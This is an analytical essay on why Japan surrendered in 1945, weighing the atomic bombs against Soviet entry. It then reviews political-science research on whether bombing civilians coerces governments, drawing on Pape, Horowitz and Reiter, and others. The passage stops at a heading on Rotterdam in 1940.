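Hirohito's own reaction that morning is more informative. He sent for Kido, told him that Soviet entry made it "all the more urgent" to find a way to end the war, and ordered him to talk to Suzuki immediately. Wilson warns that the exact words are suspect, but Frank also accepts that the Soviet attack prompted the emperor to make his government face the question of ending the war. The words "all the more" imply that Hirohito already thought the matter urgent, which roughly fits Kido's image of the scale.

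Wilson also questions why the destruction of Hiroshima would have persuaded leaders who had shrugged off the destruction of 66 other cities. American bombers attacked 25 cities in the three weeks before Hiroshima, and eight of them suffered more damage than Hiroshima did, though none had as many casualties. A raid by 500 bombers could drop four to five kilotons of bombs, while the Hiroshima bomb had an explosive force of 16 kilotons. Yet the records show council members referring to the air campaign only twice, once in May and once at the imperial conference on 9–10 August, when Suzuki said the people could not withstand the raids any longer. At the same conference, Hiranuma asked what the army would do about atomic bombs, and Umezu replied that air raids would never make it surrender.

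This is strong evidence that the deaths at Hiroshima did not by themselves persuade Japan's leaders. Wilson goes further and doubts that they saw the bomb as fundamentally different from other raids. That is harder to believe, because officers argued about how many more atomic bombs the Americans could make. Schelling's point about pain still to come also applies here. Even if Hiroshima looked much like Tokyo from the ground, a government had reason to expect worse than it had already endured if one aircraft could now cause as much destruction as hundreds.

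### What the leaders told the troops and the public

Hirohito did not mention the atomic bomb in his message to the armed forces on 17 August. He said that now that the Soviet Union had entered the war, continuing to fight "under the present conditions at home and abroad" would only cause more damage and endanger the foundation of the empire. Wilson calls Soviet entry the only reason the emperor gave, but Hirohito also referred to conditions at home.

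Hasegawa thinks the message shows that Soviet entry was the more powerful argument for officers who still wanted to fight. Frank thinks Hirohito cited Soviet entry to suit overseas commanders. He adds that officials drafted the message at the same time as the broadcast of 15 August and held it back until they needed it. Anami had already warned the imperial conference that the troops overseas might not obey. Frank is right that the message is weak evidence of Hirohito's own motives. But Frank also argues that the war could not end until the armed forces complied, so helping to secure their obedience was a substantial part of ending it.

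Suzuki's radio address of 15 August supports Hasegawa's case better, because Suzuki was speaking to civilians. He said that Soviet entry had prompted the cabinet to make its final decision, and that the atomic bomb, which the enemy would clearly use again, threatened the existence of the nation and the *kokutai*. In his biography, he likewise describes the Soviet invasion as what Japan had "tried to avoid at any cost". But in his testimony of December 1945 he credited the bomb, so it is hard to draw a firm conclusion either way from his statements.

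Hirohito did not mention the Soviet Union at the imperial conference, which remains awkward for Hasegawa's argument. Hasegawa argues that the leaders avoided the subject, partly without realising it, because they felt betrayed and were ashamed of having relied on Moscow. This is believable of Togo, but it is too convenient as a general rule, because the theory would then gain support whether or not leaders mentioned the Soviet attack. Hasegawa is more careful when he writes about the emperor directly. He says it is difficult to document how the Soviet factor influenced Hirohito and his close advisers, and he offers his account of their thinking as conjecture.

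### Hasegawa's view in 2023

Richard Rhodes, who wrote a Pulitzer Prize-winning history of the atomic bomb, said Hasegawa had persuaded him that the two bombings did not drive Japan's decision to surrender. *Why Japan Surrendered*, an article about Hasegawa's interpretation, quotes him.

Hasegawa has become more explicit about the limits of the evidence. In *What role did the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki …* (2023), an updated version of a 2019 interview, he says that there is "no smoking gun" and that "everything is speculation". He still thinks the circumstantial evidence favours Soviet entry over both bombs combined, and he concludes that Soviet entry "in the wake of the atomic bombs had a decisive impact" on the decision to surrender.

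That wording leaves open the possibility that the bombs mattered too, and he had already accepted in his letter to Asada that Hiroshima and Soviet entry had a cumulative effect. The Soviets attacked three days after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, so the surviving records can't show how Japan's government would have reacted to Soviet entry alone. Historians might learn more about what the emperor was thinking if they could read all the records, but Hasegawa notes that Anami's diary and the Imperial Household Agency's records were still closed to researchers.

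## Would Japan have surrendered anyway, and was it punishment that worked?

Historians have tried to weigh the atomic bombs against the Soviet attack by asking what would have happened without one or the other. The best-known answer comes from the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, which gave its opinion in July 1946 that Japan would have surrendered even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry or a planned invasion. It thought Japan would certainly have done so by 31 December 1945, and in all probability by 1 November, the day the Americans meant to land on Kyushu. The historian Herbert Feis, quoted in The New York Review of Books, wrote in the 1960s that there could be no "well-grounded dissent" from this opinion.

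### The Survey's forecast

The Survey argued that the emperor, Kido, Suzuki, Togo and Yonai had decided by May 1945 to end the war, even on Allied terms, and spent the remaining months trying to overcome the army's opposition. Some of the testimony it collected fits this. Suzuki ordered a study of Japan's fighting capacity almost as soon as he took office. Sakomizu, who carried it out, concluded in May that Japan could not continue the war because of its shipping losses, precarious food supply, inability to build aircraft and the public's antiwar mood.

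But by the Survey's own account, the Supreme War Council was not yet ready to accept the Allies' terms that month. Its members wanted the war to end, but they thought they could negotiate better terms as long as Japan could exact "heavy sacrifices" by fighting on.

The council's deadlock is a bigger problem for the forecast. According to the Survey, the council split three to three on 20 June and was still evenly split on the night of 9–10 August. The Survey concluded that the atomic bombs had changed no votes. By the same test, neither had the blockade or the firebombing. The deadlock ended only when Suzuki brought in the emperor, and the Survey itself said Hiroshima helped make that possible. It never identified what would have made it possible by 1 November without the bomb or a Soviet attack.

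Barton Bernstein found that the Survey's evidence did not support its conclusion. Hasegawa calls this critique "devastating" and quotes Bernstein's verdict that the Survey is "an unreliable guide" on such questions. Konoe's claim that the emperor had secretly told him to accept any terms would support the Survey if true, but Togo's cables from the same month count against that claim.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Bombers Defeated Japan* points out that the Survey's forecast also assumed the air attack would keep growing. According to Frank, the Americans had 1,002 B-29 bombers in the Mariana Islands on 1 August and expected to have 1,648 by early 1946. So the forecast doesn't show what Japan would have done if the Americans had stopped attacking its civilians.

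Robert Newman's work raises a different objection, that many more people would have died while the Allies waited for a surrender. *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History* (Bernstein, 2023) cites Newman for an estimate that about 100,000 people died each week the war went on, many of them civilians elsewhere in Asia. At that rate, a surrender on 31 October instead of 15 August would have meant about 1.1 million more deaths. Even if the forecast was right, a surrender in the autumn would have been a very different outcome from the one in August.

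### Hunger and the blockade

The best reason to expect Japan to surrender eventually was its food shortage. Japan entered the war with six million tons of merchant shipping, barely enough for its needs. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey calculated that the Allies sank 88 per cent of the merchant shipping Japan had available during the war. Submarines sank more than half of the lost tonnage and aircraft most of the rest. In the last months of the war, B-29s dropped mines that closed the Inland Sea and disrupted every major port in the home islands.

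Frank describes the effect on the food supply. The rice harvest fell from 10 million tons in 1942 to 8.8 million in 1944, and in November 1945 the government expected only 6.4 million for the coming year. The average person's daily intake had dropped from about 2,000 calories in 1941 to 1,640. Nearly half the population lived on the main island, Honshu, from Tokyo westwards, while most of the food came from the north and from parts of Kyushu. Ships had once carried food between regions, but by August only a modest railway network was left.

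On 11 August the American air command issued orders that put transport ahead of cities, listing 67 transport targets and 35 urban areas. The Survey later judged that about two days of attacks could have cut the rail links between the islands and broken the lines on Honshu. Frank thinks this would have put about half the population in danger of starving.

Japan's leaders knew the food supply was failing. The vice army minister admitted to parliament that Japan could fight for at most another year on the food it had. The staff papers for the imperial conference of June 1945 also warned of the problem, but the conference still approved Ketsu-go, the plan to defend the home islands against invasion.

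Shortages therefore can't show when a government will surrender. Bernstein makes this point in reply to Edward Fuller, who had argued from economic and military statistics that the atomic bombs were unnecessary. Leaders may put keeping their positions or avoiding disgrace ahead of the population's welfare, so historians have to study what leaders said and did as well as the country's shortages. Emergency measures under the occupation delayed the worst of Japan's food crisis until May and June 1946. Hunger gives some reason to think that Japan would have had to stop fighting by spring 1946, or earlier if the railways had stopped running, but little reason to think it would have surrendered by 1 November 1945.

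### Removing one shock at a time

Hasegawa thinks Soviet entry without the atomic bombs would have ended the war "almost certainly before November 1", though at the start of the same essay he says only that it "might have". He expects that by early September the Soviets would have held Manchuria, southern Sakhalin, all the Kuril Islands and possibly Korea, and that Japan's elite would then have hurried to surrender to the Americans before Moscow could claim a part in the occupation. Bernstein, whom he quotes, also thought a surrender by November "far more likely than not" in this case, but he assumed continued heavy bombing and a "strangling blockade". Asada wrote only that there was "a possibility" that Japan would have held out past November, which is compatible with both views.

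Hasegawa doubts that the two bombs would have made Japan surrender if the Soviet Union had not entered the war. He thinks Japan would have kept waiting for Moscow's answer even after Nagasaki. The Americans could have used a third bomb some time after 19 August and a fourth in early September, and Hasegawa admits that he cannot say how many bombs it would have taken to force a surrender.

He also assumes that Moscow would have kept Japan waiting, but Molotov could have refused to mediate and still not declared war. Sakomizu told the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey that Suzuki and Togo had decided to approach the United States directly if the Soviets refused. He said this after the war, and his memoirs contradict each other. If he was right, though, a refusal alone might have had some of the effect that Hasegawa attributes to the Soviet invasion.

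Overy (2025), a historian of air power and the Second World War, thinks Japan would probably have surrendered in August "bombs or not". He gives more weight to food shortages, evacuation, the firebombing and fear of communism. In his account, Hiroshima had little effect because nobody in Tokyo knew for sure what had happened there, and the investigators' preliminary report arrived only on 10 August, after the emperor had intervened. That date is hard to reconcile with Sakomizu's memory of receiving Dr Nishina's findings on the evening of 8 August. In any case, ministers had known since 7 August that Truman was calling the weapon an atomic bomb.

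Overy also believes that by June the emperor had accepted that Japan must surrender unconditionally so long as the imperial system survived. Togo's cables from July are evidence against this. Overy's August date is more convincing, because his scenario still includes the Soviet attack.

These counterfactuals remove different things:

| Author | Removed | Still present | Expected surrender |
|---|---|---|---|
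| U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey | Atomic bombs, Soviet entry, planned invasion | Blockade, heavier conventional bombing | Probably by 1 November, certainly by 31 December |
| Hasegawa | Atomic bombs | Soviet entry, blockade, conventional bombing | Almost certainly before 1 November |
| Hasegawa | Soviet entry | Two atomic bombs, blockade, conventional bombing | Probably not before 1 November |
| Overy | Atomic bombs | Soviet entry, blockade, conventional bombing | Probably August |
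| Pape | Atomic bombs and all strategic bombing | Soviet entry, blockade, loss of Okinawa | About the same time in August |

Only Pape considers what would have happened without the bombing of cities, and even he assumes the blockade stays in place. We can use the others to judge whether Japan would have surrendered without an atomic bomb, but not whether it would have surrendered if the Americans had never bombed its civilians.

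### An earlier promise to keep the emperor

Hasegawa also asks what would have happened if Stalin had signed the Potsdam Declaration and Truman had kept the draft's promise of a constitutional monarchy. He doubts that Japan would have accepted at once. The army would still have wanted its three other conditions, and it might also have refused a constitutional monarchy, because that was not what it meant by the *kokutai*. But the peace party would have had terms it could defend, and it would have known from Stalin's signature that Moscow would not mediate. Hasegawa thinks the war might have ended sooner, possibly before the Americans used the atomic bomb.

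Frank thinks the intercepted cables show that a promise about the emperor would not have brought surrender by itself. He argues that any American official who read Togo's rejection of Sato's advice in July would have concluded the same.

That is probably right for July, when Togo still hoped for better terms through Moscow. But on 9 August, with that hope gone, the emperor's position was the only condition he wanted. A promise about the emperor might therefore have achieved much more in August than in July. It could at least have shortened the argument over Byrnes's reply, since much of that argument was about the emperor's status. Bernstein thinks that changed terms together with Soviet entry, amid the blockade and the bombing, "might well have produced" a surrender before November.

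Pape is right that Washington never committed itself to keeping the emperor, and he dismisses American concessions as a cause of the surrender for that reason. But even the very weak assurance in Byrnes's terms seems to have helped, since Suzuki argued for accepting them by saying that they left some hope for the emperor.

### Punishment, denial or fear of revolt

Everyone agrees that the Allies coerced Japan. The disagreement is about which kind of coercion did it.

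The case for punishment is that Japan's leaders gave in to spare the country worse harm. In 1946 the physicist Karl Compton, whom Pape quotes, attributed the surrender to the experience of an atomic bomb together with "the dread of many more". The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey similarly thought it was enough that the United States had shown it could burn every city and starve the people. In Sakomizu's paraphrase, Hirohito told the first imperial conference that surrender was the only way to save the nation from destruction.

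One argument against this is Wilson's objection that the same leaders had been unmoved by the burning of their other cities. Overy writes in *Rain of Ruin*, as quoted in Ross Mahoney's review, that these leaders saw the atomic attacks as an "extension" of the firebombing.

Pape goes further and argues that conventional bombing had already destroyed so much that atomic bombs could add little, and that the "hostage" was "already dead". This is wrong, because most Japanese people were still alive and about half of them were at risk of starvation if the railways failed, so the Americans could still threaten much more harm. Pape is more convincing when he points out that civilians did not press the government to surrender.

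Pape classifies the case as denial, an argument he first published in 1993. He argues that three events convinced Japan's leaders they could not hold the home islands. The blockade cut off supplies from abroad, the loss of Okinawa in June put American tactical aircraft within range of Kyushu, and the rapid collapse of the army in Manchuria suggested that the army at home would do no better. This explains well why Hirohito complained about the military at the first imperial conference and said he did not expect its performance to improve.

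The third of these events came too late to influence the emperor's first decision, which he made before accurate reports had reached Tokyo. Frank found that the Japanese command in Manchuria at first reported an attack by three Soviet infantry divisions and two armoured brigades. There were actually fifteen and eight, not counting another force advancing from the west. Pape cites the official British history in support, but according to that history, the Soviet declaration of war mattered because it ended the last hope of a negotiated peace. This diplomatic loss did not show that the army would fail to defend the beaches.

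The blockade had not made Ketsu-go impossible either. Bernstein estimated from American postwar figures that Japan would still have had about 608,000 barrels of aviation fuel on 1 November. Ten thousand suicide flights would have needed about 50,000 barrels, and even 5,000 flights might have sunk about 80 ships and damaged 900. These figures are shaky, because investigators could locate only 316,000 barrels for the army and navy, and nobody knows how much the Japanese could have moved to the right airfields under air attack. Still, a planner in Tokyo had some reason to think that the Americans would suffer heavy losses on the first day of an invasion.

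Pape counts the blockade as denial because it deprived factories and forces of oil and raw materials, but it also starved people. Before the First World War, the law of blockade had exempted food for civilians. Frank explains that Britain and Germany dropped the exemption during that war, and that the American blockade of Japan followed the new practice and threatened millions of non-combatants with death by starvation. That part of the blockade was punishment by the definition used here. A verdict that punishment failed and denial succeeded depends partly on counting the whole blockade as denial. Pape is more careful in his table of cases than in his text. In the table, he marks punishment a failure and denial a success, but calls the effect of the nuclear threat "uncertain".

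A third explanation is that Japan's elite surrendered because it feared a revolt that would overthrow the monarchy. Yonai put this most strongly. On 12 August he called the bombs and Soviet entry a godsend, but told Takagi that he wanted peace because he was "afraid of domestic conditions", not because of the bombs, Soviet entry or the enemy's attacks. Konoe had warned the emperor about a communist revolution in February, and Kido met the head of the Tokyo police on 13, 14 and 15 August to hear about possible unrest. Frank lists about a dozen such warnings, from army leaders as well as civilians, and notes that the emperor himself repeatedly mentioned the situation at home. *The Specter of Revolution: The Domestic Sources of Japan's Decision to Surrender* observes that scholars have mostly stressed the military situation.

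Bombing helped cause this fear. Overy notes that villages and small towns struggled to feed the people who fled the firebombing, which made unrest more likely. Japan's leaders remembered how the home fronts in Russia and Germany had collapsed in 1917 and 1918. The uprising that Douhet predicted never came, but the government may have made peace partly because it expected one. In Pape's formula, the cost of resisting would then include the loss of the throne, which the leaders valued far more than civilians' homes. Fuller suggested that the Americans could have let in enough food to prevent mass starvation, but Bernstein argues that this would also have eased the fear of upheaval and therefore some of the pressure to surrender.

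But military defeat and the approach of the Red Army added to the same fear, so punishment was not its only cause. The fear had also existed for at least six months without producing a surrender. The historian Jeremy Yellen, whose work Bernstein discusses, concluded that the fear was one factor among several.

Better records from before 10 August could help to separate these explanations. If punishment persuaded Hirohito and Kido to surrender, they should have talked at length about the dead and the bombing still to come, and their views should have changed after heavy raids. If denial persuaded them, they should have changed their minds after bad military news, and the officers responsible for Ketsu-go should have admitted in private that it would fail. If fear of revolt persuaded them, police reports should have reached the palace before the decision, and the men closest to the throne should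 have been the first to favor surrender, while the generals still opposed it.

The surviving evidence fits the last pattern best. Kido, Konoe, Shigemitsu and Yonai worked for peace on one condition, while Anami, Umezu and Toyoda opposed it to the end. The test is imperfect because several of the men seeking peace had favoured it for months, and no record survives of the talk in which Kido won over the emperor on 9 August. The surrender is best classed as a success for coercion in which punishment contributed, mainly through hunger and the fear of revolt, alongside military defeat and the loss of the Soviet Union as a mediator.

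### Two shocks, one case

Pape's formula also shows why nobody can divide the credit between the bomb and the Soviet attack. Suppose that on 5 August the value of continued resistance, R, was 10. If the bomb and the Soviet attack each lowered R by 6, either one alone would have left it at 4 and Japan would have fought on. Together they lowered it to −2 and Japan surrendered, so both were necessary. If each lowered R by 12 instead, either one alone would have been enough. In both cases, Japan surrenders a few days after the second shock.

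To tell them apart, a historian would need to see how Japan responded to each shock alone, but the two came too close together for that. The effects also don't simply add up as they do in this example, because the bomb made Togo press harder for Soviet mediation, which would have made the Soviet attack a worse blow. Different leaders may also have yielded to different pressures.

Japan's surrender is only one case, but it shows that a great power does not always fight until an invader overruns it, even when its leaders have sworn to. It can't prove that hurting civilians is enough to make a government surrender, because by August 1945 Japan had also lost its navy, most of its merchant ships, its German ally and its last hope of a mediator.

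## How often has bombing civilians won concessions?

Japan's surrender can't show how often punishment works, so political scientists have compared many air campaigns. They rate the danger to each target's civilians and armed forces, record whether the target gave way, and look for a pattern. The best-known comparison, published by Pape in 1996, covers 33 disputes between 1917 and 1991. He divided them into 40 cases because conditions changed partway through seven.

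### Pape's 40 cases

Pape included a dispute only if the attacker made a clear threat, demanded something important, and faced a target that could still fight. He left out the British bombing of Quteibi tribesmen in Aden in 1934, for example, because Britain wanted only a fine of 500 dollars and the surrender of some caravan raiders. A target might agree to such small demands under almost no pressure.

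He then rated each case for civilian and military vulnerability. Civilian vulnerability is medium if large parts of the population have to evacuate or otherwise change their daily lives, high if at least 1 per cent may die despite the best precautions, and very high if 5 per cent may. Military vulnerability is medium if the target's leaders thought extra effort could save the disputed territory, high if they thought even that might not save it, and very high if they thought they would almost certainly lose it.

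The table groups "high" with "very high", and "medium" with everything below it.

| Danger to civilians | Military vulnerability | Successes in all 40 cases | Successes without the nuclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 6 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| High | Lower | 2 of 8 | 0 of 6 |
| Lower | High | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Lower | Lower | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Attackers got what they demanded in 14 of the 17 cases with high military vulnerability (82 per cent) and in only 2 of the other 23 (9 per cent). Danger to civilians made much less difference. Attackers succeeded in half the cases where it was high and a third of those where it was lower. Without the four nuclear cases (Japan in August 1945, Korea in 1953, the Suez crisis of 1956 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962), the success rate is one in three for both groups.

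Of the cases on record, those in the second row come closest to testing punishment by itself. Without the nuclear cases, the row consists of Ethiopia in 1936, China from 1937, Britain from September 1940, Germany in 1942–44, Japan before August 1945, and the Afghan rebels of the 1980s. In all six, civilians were in great danger but the target still had some hope of holding out militarily, and no target gave in.

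Pape reports that his denial theory correctly predicts 37 of the 40 outcomes, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. The 37 include Korea in 1953 and Suez, where military vulnerability was only medium, because Pape makes an exception for nuclear threats. Without that exception, the theory gets 35 right, still many more than the 24 that someone would get right by predicting failure every time.

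The ratings are the weak part of the study. Pape made them himself, knowing how each dispute had ended. His measure of military vulnerability is also close to the outcome it is supposed to explain, because leaders who are almost certain they will lose a territory would probably give it up.

The civilian ratings are also loose. Pape rates the Blitz as high, although the 44,000 people killed in 1940 and 1941 were only about 0.1 per cent of the British population. He was rating what people had reason to fear, which makes sense in a study of coercion, so a "high" rating does not mean that the bombing killed one person in a hundred.

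### North Vietnam, 1965–68 and 1972

Pape also compared two American bombing efforts against North Vietnam. The first, Rolling Thunder, ran from March 1965 to the end of October 1968 and was meant to stop the North supporting the guerrillas in the South. By the end of 1967, American aircraft had hit nearly all of the 242 fixed targets on the military's list. The whole campaign killed about 52,000 civilians, or 0.3 per cent of the North's population.

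The North had little industry to lose. Its allies gave it about $1.6 billion in economic and military aid over this period, while the bombing did $370 million in measurable physical damage. The guerrillas got most of their supplies in the South, and estimates of what they needed from the North range from 15 to 34 tons a day. Bombing could not reduce the flow to anywhere near that level.

In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with 120,000 troops and more than 600 tanks and artillery pieces. An army like this used several thousand tons of fuel and ammunition a day. President Nixon first tried to frighten Hanoi by gradually moving the bombing north and adding aircraft to the region. On 2 May Le Duc Tho, the North's negotiator, told the Americans that the offensive would continue.

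The United States then mined the North's ports and attacked its supply lines. Overland imports fell from 160,000 to 30,000 tons a month, and imports by sea fell from 250,000 tons to almost nothing. At An Loc, a besieged provincial capital, the attackers were firing about 8,000 shells a day in April but fewer than 300 by early June. The invasion stalled, and in October Tho dropped the North's long-standing demand for a coalition government to replace the South Vietnamese president.

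American bombing killed about 13,000 people in the North in 1972, a quarter of Rolling Thunder's total. But Rolling Thunder lasted 44 months and the 1972 bombing about nine, so the monthly toll was slightly higher in 1972, at roughly 1,400 deaths against 1,200. Pape's claim that civilians suffered less is therefore true only of the totals. Still, such a small increase can hardly explain why a government that had endured three and a half years of bombing changed its position within months. The timing also supports Pape, since Tho refused to compromise while his army was advancing and became flexible after the advance stopped.

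One rival explanation is that the Americans were asking for less, since they no longer insisted that northern troops leave the South. Pape replies that the North turned down a similar ceasefire in May, when it held more territory than in October. Another explanation is that the Soviet Union and China made the North negotiate. But they had pressed it to negotiate in late 1971, and it invaded anyway. The Soviets kept up their aid throughout 1972, and in June China restored the aid it had cut earlier.

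Pape's account of the "Christmas bombing" of Hanoi and Haiphong that December is less convincing. South Vietnam's president had refused to sign the October agreement, and the North had begun to back away from it. American bombers attacked for less than two weeks, killing about 1,600 people in the two cities by the North's count, and the North returned to the talks. Pape believes the raids worked by damaging the supply network the North was rebuilding. But the North's offensive had already failed, and the air force put the average damage to its targets at only 32 per cent. Fear of more raids on the capital may have helped bring the North back to the talks. In any case, the raids brought only cosmetic changes to the agreement.

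The comparison is good evidence that an army's need for supplies can make its government easier to coerce. It is weaker evidence about the effect of heavy attacks on civilians, because the Americans avoided them in both periods and Pape rates civilian vulnerability as medium throughout.

### Horowitz and Reiter's 53 attempts

Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, used a statistical model to separate several influences on air coercion between 1917 and 1999, which a rating table can't easily do. According to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?*, 19 of the 53 attempts they studied (36 per cent) succeeded. They counted an attempt as a success if the target did what the attacker demanded without being attacked, or gave way shortly after an attack.

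The 36 per cent figure covers attacks on armies as well as cities, and threats that nobody had to carry out. It therefore doesn't measure how often bombing civilians succeeds, although it is sometimes taken as a success rate for bombing in general.

Their method, called probit, scores each case by multiplying each of its characteristics, such as the target's military vulnerability, by a weight and adding up the results. It then uses the bell curve to turn the score into a probability of success. A score of 0 means 50 per cent, 1 means 84 per cent and −1 means 16 per cent. A computer finds the weights that best fit the actual successes and failures. Each weight is an estimate of how much one characteristic matters among cases that are alike in the others.

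The effect of a given increase in score depends on how likely the attempt already was to succeed. Adding 0.5 would raise a 36 per cent chance of success to 56 per cent, but a 2 per cent chance to only 7 per cent.

Horowitz and Reiter found that coercion was more likely to succeed when the target's military vulnerability was higher. Civilian vulnerability and the target's type of government had no effect, although one might expect elected leaders to be more sensitive to their people's suffering.

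Success was less likely if the attacker demanded a change of leadership. A likely reason is that the leaders deciding whether to comply would lose their positions and perhaps their lives. Iraq's behaviour in 1991 fits this finding. By Pape's account, Saddam Hussein agreed in February to withdraw from Kuwait but never accepted the coalition's wider demands, which had come to include replacing his regime.

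Fifty-three cases are too few to prove that civilian suffering makes no difference. If half the targets had high civilian vulnerability and half did not, the success rates of the two halves would have to differ by about 26 percentage points before statisticians making a simple comparison would normally rule out chance. If punishment raised the chance of success from 30 to 45 per cent, a study of this size would probably not detect it. The result is therefore evidence against the large effect that Douhet expected, but a modest effect is still possible.

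The study is also not fully independent of Pape's. It tests his distinction between civilian and military vulnerability and covers the whole period he studied, so the two studies presumably share many cases.

### How long campaigns last

Allen (2007), in *Time Bombs*, studied what makes bombing campaigns end, again using campaigns from 1917 to 1999. A campaign can end because the target concedes or because the attacker gives up, so she followed each campaign over time using a method that medical researchers apply to patients who may die of different causes. She found that campaigns were more likely to end if either side was a democracy.

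Campaigns involving democracies could end sooner partly because democratic attackers lose patience, so this result is consistent with the finding that the target's type of government has no effect on success. It is no reason to think that bombing a democracy's civilians will make it surrender.

Other researchers have studied how air attacks combine with other pressures. *Air Campaign Duration and the Interaction of Air and Ground Forces* separates selective from less discriminate bombing and suggests that ground troops may lengthen selective campaigns. In *Bombing to Bargain?*, Allen and Vincent (2011) tracked the bombing and diplomacy during NATO's 78-day air campaign over Kosovo. They found that mediation mattered, as did the intensity and length of the bombing. Studying one campaign avoids comparing wars as different as Ethiopia in 1936 and Serbia in 1999, but the findings may not apply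 to other wars.

### Threats that worked without bombs

All these studies can count only recorded threats. In *Does punishment work?*, Gurantz (2022) argues that this has misled researchers about punishment. They have concentrated on well-known bombing campaigns, but governments that let themselves be bombed have usually already decided that the stakes are worth the pain. Governments that were easier to frighten may have conceded earlier or avoided the dispute altogether. Gurantz points out that scholars of nuclear deterrence avoid this mistake because they study how the threat of punishment affects diplomacy even when nobody carries it out.

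Suppose 100 governments face a threat to bomb their cities. Forty concede at once. The other 60 refuse and are bombed, and 6 of them then give in. A historian who studies only the bombing campaigns will find a success rate of 10 per cent, even though threats and bombing together won concessions from 46 of the 100 governments.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The missing cases could also lower the success rate. If another 30 governments ignored a threat and the attacker did nothing, the rate would fall to 46 out of 130, or 35 per cent. Pape acknowledges that leaving out vague threats may have excluded many that were not credible, making threats against civilians look more effective than they were.

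Pape's data does include some threats that worked. In 1938 Germany got Britain and France to press Czechoslovakia to give up the Sudetenland, without dropping a bomb on either. British planners had estimated the year before that German bombing could kill 600,000 people in 60 days, nearly 14 times as many as the Blitz later killed in two years. Pape rates both civilian and military vulnerability as high, the latter because the British and French governments did not believe they could save Czechoslovakia. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, had said so in a private letter that March. Fear of bombing may have won a major concession here, but we can't tell from this case whether it would have done so if Chamberlain had expected to win.

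Gurantz also criticises Pape for excluding disputes over small stakes. The exclusion matters for judging how useful bombing is in general, because Mueller has pointed out that the United States usually uses coercive air power when its vital interests are not at stake. It matters less when a government is deciding whether to surrender its independence, and Pape's selection is appropriate for demands of that size.

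### Attackers choose when to punish

Attackers don't choose their methods at random. Nakao's *Denial vs. Punishment* (2017) cites earlier research by Downes, who found that the balance of strength, the length of a war and the number of battle deaths affect whether a state attacks enemy civilians. In the Second World War, punishment was often a second choice. The British over Germany and the Americans over Japan turned to attacking whole cities after more precise bombing had disappointed them.

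If attackers tend to use punishment in harder disputes, it will look less effective than it is. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, 50 are easy, and either strategy would succeed in 60 per cent of them. The other 50 are hard, and either would succeed in 10 per cent. Attackers use denial in 40 of the easy disputes and 10 of the hard ones, and punishment in the rest. Denial then succeeds 25 times out of 50 and punishment only 10. Denial would appear two and a half times as effective, although both strategies are equally likely to succeed in any given dispute.

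A statistical model can correct for this only if it includes measures of what made the disputes hard. Horowitz and Reiter's model partly does, because it includes military vulnerability. A government's determination before the bombing began is harder to measure.

The bias can also make punishment look more effective than it is. Nakao built a mathematical model of a war in which each side starts with two military units. In every round, each side can attack the other's forces, attack its civilians or surrender. An attack on forces may destroy a unit, and is more likely to if the attacker has more units left. An attack on civilians causes more pain but destroys no units. While the sides are evenly matched, both attack forces. When one side has little strength left, the stronger side switches to attacking civilians to hasten the surrender.

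In such a war, many surrenders would come just after punishment, even though denial had determined who would win. Punishment could still affect how soon the war ended. Japan's surrender in 1945 can be read this way, and Nakao uses the Pacific war as an illustration.

The same problem affects research on how long wars last. Nakao reports that several studies link punishment strategies with longer wars. This could be because bombing civilians prolongs wars, or because attackers start bombing civilians when a war has already lasted a long time.

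### Mixed campaigns and disputed ratings

Outside the nuclear cases, Pape records four successes in which civilians were in great danger: the Sudetenland crisis in 1938, Warsaw in 1939, the Netherlands in 1940 and the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1982. In all four, the target was also highly vulnerable militarily. Counting cases can't show whether the danger to civilians or the military vulnerability persuaded the target, or whether both were needed. *‘Bombing to Win’ at 25* (Venable and Lukasik, 2021) summarises the criticism of Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman, who thought that Pape failed to give strategic bombing credit for reinforcing other pressures.

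Venable and Lukasik, who teach at the US Air Force's staff college, add that Pape's categories overlap. Military commanders, for example, are part of the enemy's forces, so attacking them could count as decapitation or denial. They also object that Pape counts the bombing of Germany in 1945 as a failure even though it made the Allied armies' advance much easier. That objection is fair if the question is whether bombing helps win wars, but Pape asked whether it coerces governments.

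With so few cases, a handful of judgements can change the result for punishment. The 36 non-nuclear cases include the six failures in which civilians were in great danger and military vulnerability was not high. A critic could reasonably change three ratings:

1. Japan. Pape counts conventional bombing before August 1945 as a failure and the surrender that month as a separate nuclear success. Someone who thinks that burned cities and hunger helped to bring about the surrender could count the conventional campaign as a success too. Punishment by itself then has 1 success in 6 cases.
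2. The Sudetenland. Pape notes that many military historians now believe Germany would have lost a war in 1938. He rightly goes by what leaders thought at the time, but a critic might decide that they were less certain of failure than he says and lower their military vulnerability to medium. That makes 2 successes in 7.
3. Ethiopia. Pape found no record of what the emperor thought of his military prospects. He based his medium rating partly on the view of a foreign affairs adviser, who still expected the rainy season to help the Ethiopians a few weeks before the final Italian offensives. If military vulnerability was really high, Ethiopia leaves the group, and punishment has 2 successes in 6.

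The three changes raise punishment's success rate from zero to a third. I would not accept all three, and the second is especially doubtful given Chamberlain's letter.

The same three changes have little effect on the result for denial. Attackers then succeed in 11 of the 15 non-nuclear cases with high military vulnerability (73 per cent, down from 80) and in 2 of the other 21 (10 per cent, up from zero). The evidence that military weakness makes governments concede is therefore much firmer than the evidence for any particular success rate for punishment.

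Even Pape's critics mostly accept his view of punishment. Venable and Lukasik want the air force to take strategic bombing more seriously, but they think he is probably right that attacks meant to turn civilians against their leaders do not work. In 2022 Pape still described punishment as "rarely, if ever, effective". He said Kosovo was the one case in the past hundred years where punishing civilians may have had a coercive effect, though he thought NATO's threat to invade was the more likely explanation.

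## Did punishment work at Rotterdam, in Kosovo, in Ukraine or in Iran?

Looking closely at a few cases is a better way to see what persuaded a particular government. For each case, we can ask what the attacker demanded, what it hit, what the target conceded and what other pressures the target faced. The Dutch capitulation of May 1940, Iran's acceptance of a ceasefire with Iraq in July 1988 and Serbia's withdrawal from Kosovo in June 1999 look at first like successes for punishment. Two other cases are too recent for the statistical studies. Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system every winter since 2022, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026.

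### Rotterdam, 1940

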